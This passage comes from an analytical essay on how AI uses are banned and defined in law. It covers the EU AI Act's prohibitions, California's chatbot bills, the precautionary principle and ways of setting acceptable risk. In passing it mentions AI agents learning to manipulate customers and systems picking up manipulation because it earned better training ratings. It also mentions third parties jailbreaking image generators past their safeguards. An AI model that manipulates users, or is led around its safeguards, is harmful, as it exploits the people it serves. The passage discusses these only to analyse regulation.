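Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not break it, even if the provider does. But the act probably does not cover a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home, because it exempts personal, non-professional use. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law.

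Much of the remaining text exempts harmless uses. The first ban does not cover cartoons, people who cannot be identified, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Doctors may use a program that simulates a patient's anatomy if the patient consents, or in an emergency if the patient cannot consent. Changing the background or brightness of an existing nude image does not count as manipulation, because Article 5(1b) excludes edits that neither expose more nor change the nature of a sexual act.

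These exceptions partly address an early concern. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. EDRi and its partners still fear that the final wording will lead providers to filter too much to be safe, blocking sex workers, sexual health information and consenting adults. They also argue that nobody should be liable merely because a third party can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Under the law, a possible jailbreak is not enough for liability, but a provider must consider circumvention that it can reasonably foresee, and a trick that has spread online is hard to call unforeseeable.

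### The first days of the ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the bans began to apply, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated portrait, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

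The test is strong evidence of weak filtering but does not quite establish an offence, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the portrait did not exist. A regulator that tests with real photographs needs the consent of the people in them. Mantzarlis suggests legally protecting testers who use images donated by volunteers, or giving regulators a full view of how the sites process uploads.

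NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the missing tenth site was governed by Estonian law. It also quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, who compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The count shows that most of these providers did not leave the market merely because the law changed. Because it was taken on the first day, when authorities had hardly had time to open a case, it cannot show whether enforcement will work.

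The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced action against the services people use to reach the tools as well. On the same day, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Acting through these companies may be quicker than pursuing each site, because the companies are easy to find. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the two bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

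National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the bans. According to Cuatrecasas, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems embedded in very large platforms. It would probably supervise Grok, while a national authority would supervise a small nudifier site. In some countries, several national authorities divide the work. Ireland's draft law, as the Future of Privacy Forum described it, assigned different bans to the central bank, the workplace regulator, the media regulator and the data protection authority, with a new AI office to coordinate them.

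The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which might deter it less than losing its payment provider or its place in search results.

No authority appears to have imposed a fine under Article 5 so far. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that nobody had announced any enforcement action. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called a matter concerning AI laboratories the "first enforcement test", which suggests that no one had been fined for a banned practice before then. The absence of fines could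 mean that companies stopped the banned practices voluntarily or that authorities have not looked hard.

The Commission can add a high-risk use by itself, but it can only propose a ban, which the Parliament and the Council must then pass into law. That makes sense because a ban removes a product from the market entirely. It also means that a ban adopted because safeguards are weak could remain after they improve, unless legislators made the ban conditional on weak safeguards, as they did for general-purpose image generators.

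### Live facial recognition

For police use of live facial recognition, legislators wrote a list of exceptions into the ban instead. The system compares the faces of people in a public place with a database of wanted or missing people as they walk past. Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use it unless it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
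- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real terrorist threat;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

If the police want to scan a railway station for an abducted girl, Article 5(2) allows them to use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it against the consequences for everyone else in the station. If 100,000 people pass through and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people. A more accurate system might flag five, but it would still scan the other 99,995, whom the police do not suspect of anything, so accuracy alone cannot settle whether the scan is justified.

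The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Article 5(3) then requires prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The police must show, through objective evidence or clear indications, that the scan is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets. In an emergency they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output.

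A member state that wants its police to have these exceptions must pass detailed national rules, and it may make them stricter or allow no exceptions. The ban covers only the use of live systems for law enforcement in public places. It does not forbid companies from selling these systems, and the police can search recorded footage later under different rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that most systems exempted from a ban are classed as high-risk, so their providers must still meet the requirements for that class.

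The burden of proof here is unusually divided between the provider, who must show that the system is generally fit for its job, and the police, who must justify each use to somebody outside the police. This procedure takes a lot of resources, but it suits a use whose benefit depends on the occasion. Finding an abducted girl may justify scanning a station, for example, but finding a shoplifter does not.

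### Bans that last until somebody shows safety

In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. She also called for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. She wanted authorities to show, before using remote biometric recognition in public places, that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the systems had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

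A moratorium of this kind puts the burden of proof on those who want the use allowed, as drug law does. Somebody also has to judge the proof. A drug company can apply to a regulator, which has to answer. Bachelet's proposal left each government to decide which safeguards were adequate, and a government that wants to scan its streets is likely to judge its own safeguards adequate.

In August 2025, Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for support tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

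The law contains no test that a chatbot could pass, so better evidence alone would not lift the ban, even though supporters defended it partly by pointing to chatbots that had given dangerous advice. A company with convincing trial results would have to persuade the legislature to change the law, or put a licensed professional in charge and sell a different service. Nevada had passed similar restrictions two months earlier. A narrower California law of October 2025 forbade AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. It deals with deception and leaves open whether a chatbot openly presented as one is allowed to help people.

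An expiry date alone would not solve the problem, because a three-year ban would end even if nobody had learned anything in that time. A ban that lasts until the use is proven safe may never end if nobody has a reason to pay for the study. The EU's bans at least allow laboratory work, since the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market. That exemption excludes tests under real-world conditions, which are often the ones that matter.

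### The precautionary argument and its critics

The usual justification for delaying a use is the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, from scientists and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

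One reason for precaution with AI is that some harms cannot be undone. A victim cannot recall a deepfake once thousands of people have copied it. A provider can release software to millions of people in a day, before anyone has noticed a rare failure. The provider also knows its system best, so it can produce evidence of safety most cheaply. Once hospitals, employers or police forces depend on a system, removing it becomes expensive. David Collingridge made this last point about technology generally in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that a society can easily change a technology early on, before it knows the effects, but that change has become difficult by the time it does.

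Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because refusing a technology also carries risks. A person with depression who cannot find a therapist may come to harm while the state waits for proof that chatbots are safe. If uncertainty about harm justifies forbidding the chatbot, it should also justify allowing it, because forbidding it might cause harm too.

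Some evidence suggests that waiting does harm. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. The researchers monitored the conversations so that they could step in, so the trial supports supervised use of that chatbot but provides little evidence about the many untested ones. A ban on AI therapy nevertheless applies equally to Therabot and the untested chatbots.

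Drug regulation has a longer history. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress began to require proof that drugs work. He concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Other economists attributed part of the fall to a shortage of promising discoveries, and later drugs were tested in better trials than earlier ones. The size of the loss is disputed, but it is hard to deny that delay caused some.

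Defenders of precaution can reply that the principle was never meant for every risk. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that caution secures. A tool that digitally undresses people in photographs fits the last condition well, but a therapy chatbot does not, because its users could gain a great deal.

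Critics also argue that delay slows learning, since people learn much about a technology by using it. Whether this defeats the case for waiting depends on what people can learn during the wait. Suppose an application has an 80% chance of being harmless. If it is harmless, it is worth 10 units a year for two years. If it is harmful, releasing it causes an irreversible net loss of 50 units. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50, or 6 units. If a one-year trial would reveal for certain whether it is harmful, waiting and then releasing it only if it is harmless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8 units, so waiting is better even though immediate release also has a positive expected value.

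The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible option should meet a higher standard when more information is coming. But the same numbers support the critics if the ban prevents the trial. After a year without new information, releasing the application would have an expected value of −2 units, so the regulator would keep refusing it and lose the 6 units that immediate release offered. With a 10% chance of harm instead of 20%, immediate release is worth 13 units and waiting for the trial only 9, so even a perfect trial would not justify the delay.

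Much of the dispute is about whether a ban allows supervised trials, and who pays for them. The exemptions in Illinois's law do not mention clinical trials, so researchers who wanted to repeat the Therabot study there would first have to work out whether doing so would be legal.

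## Writing criteria that separate harmful uses from benign ones

After deciding to ban a use, legislators have to define it so that the ban covers harmful cases but not the harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a call centre can use software to detect anger in people's voices. The EU's ban on emotion recognition applies if the centre uses the software on its staff, but not if it uses it on customers to help staff deal with angry callers. Both examples come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), and the centre could use the same program for both.

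Even a technique that sounds sinister can be harmless. Images that flash by too quickly for people to notice might push them into buying something, but they might also help students learn a language. The Commission does not consider the second use manipulation if the students know about the technique and agree to it.

Harmful uses are harder to separate from benign ones when a system is general-purpose, because it has no single use to describe. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, and that users, who know their own plans, may not know the weaknesses. With an AI agent, the user sets only the goal and the agent chooses the means. If a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, the agent might discover that making customers feel guilty works, and so manipulate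 them even though the company's purpose was ordinary and no person chose that method.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. Most rules are both, and the errors depend on which feature of the application the rule uses.

| Feature | Example of a rule | Catches wrongly | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | No subliminal images | A language course whose students agreed to them | Manipulation that people notice but cannot resist |
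| Capability | No chatbot that could encourage self-harm | Nearly every chatbot, however well guarded | Harms that nobody thought to list |
| Intended purpose | No software sold for rating workers' moods | A role-play trainer whose scores nobody else sees | The same software sold as "voice analytics" |
| Setting | No emotion recognition at work | A burnout warning that the staff asked for | The same software at a border |
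| Effect | No software that leads to serious harm | A careful provider whose user had other troubles | Slow harm that nobody traces to the software |
| User's intent | No use meant to deceive | Fake phishing emails in security training | A system that learned to deceive by itself |

Before release, a regulator can examine a system's technique, its capabilities and the purpose its provider states. The customer often chooses the setting, and effects and intentions mostly become visible once people use the system. So a rule about effects is the hardest to apply in advance, although it is closest to what legislators care about. The AI Act's ban on manipulation addresses this by also covering harm that is "reasonably likely".

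Legislators can combine several features, as all the EU bans do, but each added condition lets more harmful uses escape the ban. Suppose a ban has four independent conditions, and an authority can establish each one in 90% of harmful cases. It can then establish all four in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of those cases, so about a third of harmful uses escape. The extra conditions do protect harmless uses well. If each condition also holds in 30% of harmless cases, all four hold in 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, of them.

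### Emotion recognition at work and school

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from such data, which include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that judges the tone of an employee's emails from the words alone. It also doesn't cover software that counts how often a newsreader smiles, unless the software infers that she is happy. Nor does it cover detecting pain or fatigue, because the act's preamble classes these as physical states rather than emotions.

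The Commission interprets the setting broadly, so a workplace can be a car or a video call. The ban protects job applicants and volunteers as well as employees. A person at home may use a language app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

It interprets the exceptions narrowly. "Medical" covers certified medical devices, such as a system that helps an employee with autism, but not general checks for stress, burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves. The employer must also consider whether something less intrusive would work.

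The ban covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger, but not one that tracks only its customers' anger. It is less clear whether the ban covers a call centre that uses such software to train its staff. The Commission would allow this if the results never reach the personnel department and don't affect anyone's job. But Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a court might disagree. The condition is also hard to check, because a manager can ask the trainer who did well.

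The choice of settings is harder to defend than the exceptions. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, shares EDRi's objection that the ban does not cover police and border authorities, and notes that the European Parliament tried to include them. The gap therefore comes from a political decision, and better drafting of the current clause would not close it.

### Social scoring and credit scoring

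A bank's credit score and a government's "trustworthiness" score both reduce a person's past to a number. Article 5(1)(c) separates them mainly by where the data come from and what happens to the person. The ban covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or both.

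The European Commission gives the example of a town that scores its residents on things like late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The ban covers this even if a person reviews the score, as long as the score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the decision.

The ban does not cover an ordinary credit score based on income, expenses and debts if the lender follows consumer credit law. That law specifies what information a lender may consider and excludes data from social networks. Much of the ban's precision therefore comes from another statute, and a landlord who scores tenants may have no comparable list.

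Suppose a lender reads applicants' bank statements and lowers the score of anyone who buys lottery tickets. Spending is financial information, but gambling is also a personal habit. If 6% of lottery players fail to repay, compared with 4% of other borrowers, the lender has a correlation. The Commission objects to data with "no apparent connection" to the purpose of a score, but it does not explain whether a correlation counts as one. If an authority investigated, the lender would have to show that the data were relevant and the treatment proportionate.

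One of the Commission's own answers is just as debatable. It accepts that an authority may use data on how people behaved in refugee camps, such as whether they followed the rules, to decide on their resettlement or employment, because such data are "relevant". It does not explain why obedience in a camp would show that someone is suited to a job.

### Crime prediction based "solely" on a profile

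Article 5(1)(d) forbids AI that uses only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime already support that assessment.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. According to García Majado, Parliament had proposed banning predictions based on profiling even if other information contributed, and covering minor administrative offences as well as crimes. Several member states already used such tools, and the final version was weaker. Read literally, the final text would let a police force escape the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The European Commission tries to prevent this by requiring any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

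The ban covers a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It doesn't cover one that predicts which districts will have burglaries, because that system assesses places. But if police add the district's score to a resident's profile, the system is then assessing a person.

The Commission gives the example of a judge who uses a tool to estimate a suspect's risk of committing another offence when deciding whether to detain them before trial. Developers trained the tool on other people's criminal histories and on factors such as age group, income and employment. The Commission places it outside the ban because the judge also has facts about the case. But it would be odd if a tool based entirely on such traits were lawful because of what the judge knows. The exception to the ban also concerns a person's involvement in a crime, whereas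 this tool predicts a future one, so it is doubtful that the tool falls outside the ban.

California legislators addressed the same weakness in SB 947, a 2026 bill on dismissing and disciplining workers. The bill would forbid employers to rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions, and an employer that relied "primarily" on one would need a person to corroborate the output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The word "primarily" makes it harder to avoid the rule with a token human signature, but it also creates a new argument about how much reliance meets that standard.

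### Manipulation that causes "significant harm"

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) depends most heavily on questions of degree. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of "materially" distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

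The European Commission interprets "purposefully" to include manipulation that no person intended, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because manipulation earned it better ratings during training. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it can accumulate, and how vulnerable the affected people are, but it gives no number for any of these.

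In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider has taken no suitable precautions and some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer heart attacks, the ban applies even if the provider meant well. The ban does not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs some temporary discomfort.

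Under the Commission's guidelines, a companion chatbot, which imitates a friend or partner, may be banned if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It is not banned if its humanlike design makes it more appealing and keeps users engaged but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment. The same product could fit either description, and its provider might find out which only after release. Some users may become dependent while most do not, and the guidelines do not specify how many would be too many.

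### One camera and four people

To see the effect of these choices, suppose a company sells a camera system that detects drooping eyelids, yawns and frowns in faces, and reports fatigue or mood. The table shows how the emotion recognition ban would apply to four people.

| Person watched | Fatigue | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | Outside the ban | Inside, unless strictly necessary for safety |
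| Pupil | Outside, if the software really measures fatigue | Inside |
| Call-centre worker | Outside, on the same condition | Inside, except perhaps for training |
| Shopper | Outside | Outside, but high-risk |

The driver's fatigue alarm is the easiest case, because it measures a physical state and may prevent a crash. An alarm for anger needs the safety exception. The European Commission allows an employer to measure stress or lack of concentration when either creates a specific danger, for example near dangerous machines. A lorry on a motorway seems comparable. The employer could not use the same readings to assess the driver's performance.

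The distinction between fatigue and mood is hard to apply to a pupil. The ban covers software that infers a pupil's interest or attention, but a bored pupil and a tired one can both have half-closed eyes. The same problem arises with a call-centre worker. A fatigue monitor in a call centre prevents no obvious accident, and although it might fall outside the ban, employment and data protection law could still forbid it.

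This clause protects the shopper least. If the shop secretly reads her mood to offer more expensive goods when she is most likely to buy, the Commission calls that manipulation. The ban on manipulation still requires significant harm, which a ruinous loan might cause but an overpriced coat probably would not. The shop must also avoid monitoring its cashiers, who work in front of the same camera.

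### Escaping by relabelling

The ban covers the company's "engagement monitor" for classrooms, but the company could rename it a "drowsiness alert". The Commission has said that calling an emotion an "attitude" does not remove it from the ban. The drowsiness label is harder to reject because the ban does not cover detecting fatigue. An authority could check whether the new name is accurate by running the software on recordings of pupils who had slept well but were bored. If the alarm went off, the software would be measuring something other than drowsiness.

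A provider can also put the disclaimer in its contract. It might forbid customers to use a general-purpose assistant for hiring but publish sample code that ranks CVs. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidance on high-risk systems, that clause does not by itself determine the assistant's intended purpose. As Paul Weiss explains, the provider must exclude high-risk uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials, so the sample code would count against the provider.

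The bans need a somewhat different answer, because a provider may not know where its customers will use its software. The European Commission expects the provider to exclude banned uses in its terms, give suitable instructions and build in safeguards where feasible. The provider must also act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system. A provider that runs the software on its own platform is more likely to learn of misuse than one that sells a copy and has no further contact with the customer, so the second provider has less to do. The Commission does not want providers to monitor all their customers for misuse.

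Relabelling a system is least useful for avoiding the manipulation ban, because that ban does not depend on the system's intended purpose. Hardly any company advertises that its product manipulates people, so the drafters based the ban on the system's objective or effect instead. An authority can therefore disregard the company's marketing, but it needs evidence of what the system does to people.

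### California's attempt to ban a capability

In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that based a ban on what a chatbot is capable of doing. Assembly Bill 1064, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered companion chatbots, which it defined as generative AI that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship with a user", according to GovTech's *Child-Safety Chatbot Bill Clears Senate*. Tech Policy Press reported that companies could not have offered one to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

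Taken literally, that is a very demanding test. Suppose a well-guarded chatbot sends children five million replies a day and encourages self-harm in one out of every ten million. That would happen about once every two days. The provider can foresee this, so the chatbot fails the test, as does one that is a thousand times more dangerous. A court might have read the words more leniently, but companies would have had to risk offering their chatbots before knowing how courts would rule.

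Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that young people have to learn to use AI safely. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported critics' objection that the bill would have required factually accurate answers and so made companies and regulators judge what is true.

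The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, replied the same day with *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), in which the group's founder, James Steyer, called the veto "deeply disappointing". The group blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign and described the bill as a set of fundamental safety requirements that chatbots would have to meet before companies offered them to minors. Lobbying may well have influenced the outcome, but this does not answer Newsom's point that perhaps no chatbot could meet the requirements. The group could have replied that children should then do without companion chatbots until one could. That is a coherent precautionary position, but taking it means conceding that the bill might have worked as a ban.

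Newsom had signed a narrower law hours before the veto (Newsday, 2025). That law, SB 243, requires chatbot platforms to respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts, remind minors that they are talking to AI and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

Bauer-Kahan then worked with two other legislators on two new bills. One of them, SB 1119, passed the Senate 39–0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Adam's Law, as it is called, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. Operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects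 a threat of self-harm. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) adds that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

OpenAI supported the new law, partly because it preserved access to AI tools. The main change was that the law tells operators what to do instead of asking what a chatbot could conceivably do. A company can show that a time limit works, but it cannot show that a language model will never say something terrible. The weakness is that an operator could meet these duties and its chatbot could still harm a child in a short conversation that the detector missed.

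Newsom did not reject every bill that critics called too broad. Lecher reports that on the same day he signed a law requiring social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the law defined these features so broadly that it amounted to a full ban for that age group. One difference is that infinite scroll and autoplay are separate features, which a company can remove more easily than a capability of a language model.

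### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle most of a question in advance, and standards, which leave more of it to whoever decides the case. "No chatbot sessions longer than an hour for children" would be a rule, and "no harmful chatbot use by children" would be a standard. The rule is easy to follow and enforce, but it would cut off a long French lesson and allow fifty minutes of dangerous advice. Companies can also get around it, for example by ending each session after 59 minutes and starting another. The standard could handle all of these cases, but a company might not know whether it had broken the law until a court decided.

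The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often similar cases arise. A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. If it costs €1 million more to draft but saves €20,000 per case, it is cheaper after 50 cases. Uses of emotion recognition in call centres are common and similar enough to suit a rule. Manipulation takes too many forms for a rule, and a list of forbidden tricks would soon be out of date.

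Vagueness matters more when the penalties are high. A company facing a fine of up to 7% of its turnover may abandon a lawful smoking-cessation chatbot because it cannot be sure what "significant harm" means. In response, the European Commission interprets the bans narrowly, which protects such products but misses some harmful ones.

Guidance can resolve much of the uncertainty about individual words. An employer now knows that "workplace" includes job interviews, and a transport company knows that fatigue does not count as an emotion. But the guidelines are not binding, so a company that relies on the training exception for emotion recognition could still lose in court. The Commission also cannot use guidance to extend that ban to borders, because the article clearly limits it to work and education.

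Examples help most when they include the facts that decide the case, and many of the Commission's do not. It places credit scoring outside the social scoring ban if the data are "relevant" and the treatment is "proportionate", but a lender and an authority would dispute those very points. A more useful example would describe two lenders that use the same data except for one item, and explain why only one lender's scoring is acceptable.

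Review clauses can correct mistakes that drafters did not foresee, but only if somebody collects the cases. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines in light of experience, which it can do faster than Parliament and the Council can amend the act. There is little experience to use so far because there are no known fines under Article 5, but authorities could already publish anonymised accounts of the products they examined, including those they took no action against.

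## How safe is safe enough, and how sure the regulator must be

A regulator that asks for proof of safety has to choose how much risk to allow and how sure it must be that an application stays within that limit. Suppose the hospital's triage tool would sort 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have melanoma. Trials suggest it would put 20 of those 200 in the slow queue, but the trials were small, so the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 31. If the regulator allows 35 such errors a year, it can be almost certain that the tool complies. If it allows 20, the tool is about as likely to exceed the limit as to stay within it.

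Regulators have four main ways of setting the limit, and they can lead to different decisions about the same tool. For comparison, suppose the hospital currently sorts patients by their family doctors' letters, and this method puts 30 melanoma patients a year in the slow queue.

### A fixed failure rate

In civil aviation, a failure that could cause a catastrophe may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents this figure as a model for AI. European guidance on certifying large aircraft explains where it came from. Accident records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The drafters decided that new designs should do no worse, which meant one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures,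 a number described in the guidance as arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them.

The limit protects people only if somebody classifies the failure correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct the problem. The limit for major failures is 10,000 times looser. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Aviation authorities require a stricter development process for software whose errors would be more dangerous, but they don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate for software by itself.

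A limit of one missed melanoma per 1,000 patients would allow ten a year, so the triage tool would fail. In a clinic where only 100 of 10,000 patients had melanoma, the same tool would miss about ten and pass, although it was no better at recognising the disease. A tool that labelled everybody urgent would miss none and pass, but it would be useless for sorting patients. A fixed limit on missed cases therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms.

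### Comparison with present practice

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. That phrase is already a legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The draft principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers and no higher. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

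A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. If average drivers have ten injury crashes over a given distance and careful ones have six, a vehicle that has eight beats the average but fails the British standard. The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Neither figure compares the cars with careful drivers alone, but the reductions are so large that the cars could meet the standard even if careful drivers crash much less often than average.

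The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, local collision records are not always reliable, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Its ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour instead, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still make a rare mistake that no careful person would. The annual monitoring that the act requires might reveal such mistakes, but only after release.

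Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. Even a vehicle that meets the standard makes the roads safer only if it replaces worse driving. A robotaxi does so when its passenger would otherwise have driven home exhausted, but probably not when the passenger would have taken the train.

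The triage tool passes this kind of test, because it misses 20 melanomas and the doctors' letters miss 30. But a hospital with a worse system would have to accept a worse tool. The hospital may also not know how many melanomas the letters miss, if nobody has counted them.

### Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. When the cost and the risk are close, the employer must therefore take the precaution.

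Suppose the provider could add a second model that rechecks every "not urgent" photograph. The model would cost €300,000 a year and catch 12 of the 20 missed melanomas. If avoiding each delay is worth €20,000, the benefit is €240,000. The cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the provider would have to add the model. The provider could refuse a version that cost €3 million.

This method determines how much effort a provider must make, but it doesn't limit the risk that remains. A very dangerous application could pass because every further precaution was expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive addressed this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) by suggesting that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is generally intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it.

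### Benefit weighed against risk

Medicines regulators approve chemotherapy drugs that can kill patients but would reject a headache pill with the same side effects, because they weigh the risk against the benefit to the patient. Using the triage tool instead of the doctors' letters would mean ten fewer missed melanomas. Its risks include sending healthy people to urgent appointments, which frightens them and takes up places that others need. A regulator would probably approve the tool if it sent only a few more healthy people to these appointments than the letters do.

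Under EU medical device law, how far a manufacturer must reduce risk also depends on the device's benefit. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in operations. Reducing its power below the effective level would make it less dangerous but also useless, so the law doesn't require that.

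Weighing benefit against risk is easiest to defend when the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse, as a cancer patient can refuse chemotherapy. With the CV-ranking tool, the employer saves time while the applicants suffer from the errors, and most of them have no practical way to opt out. The provider also usually estimates the benefits itself, and it has a reason to exaggerate them.

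### What Article 9 requires

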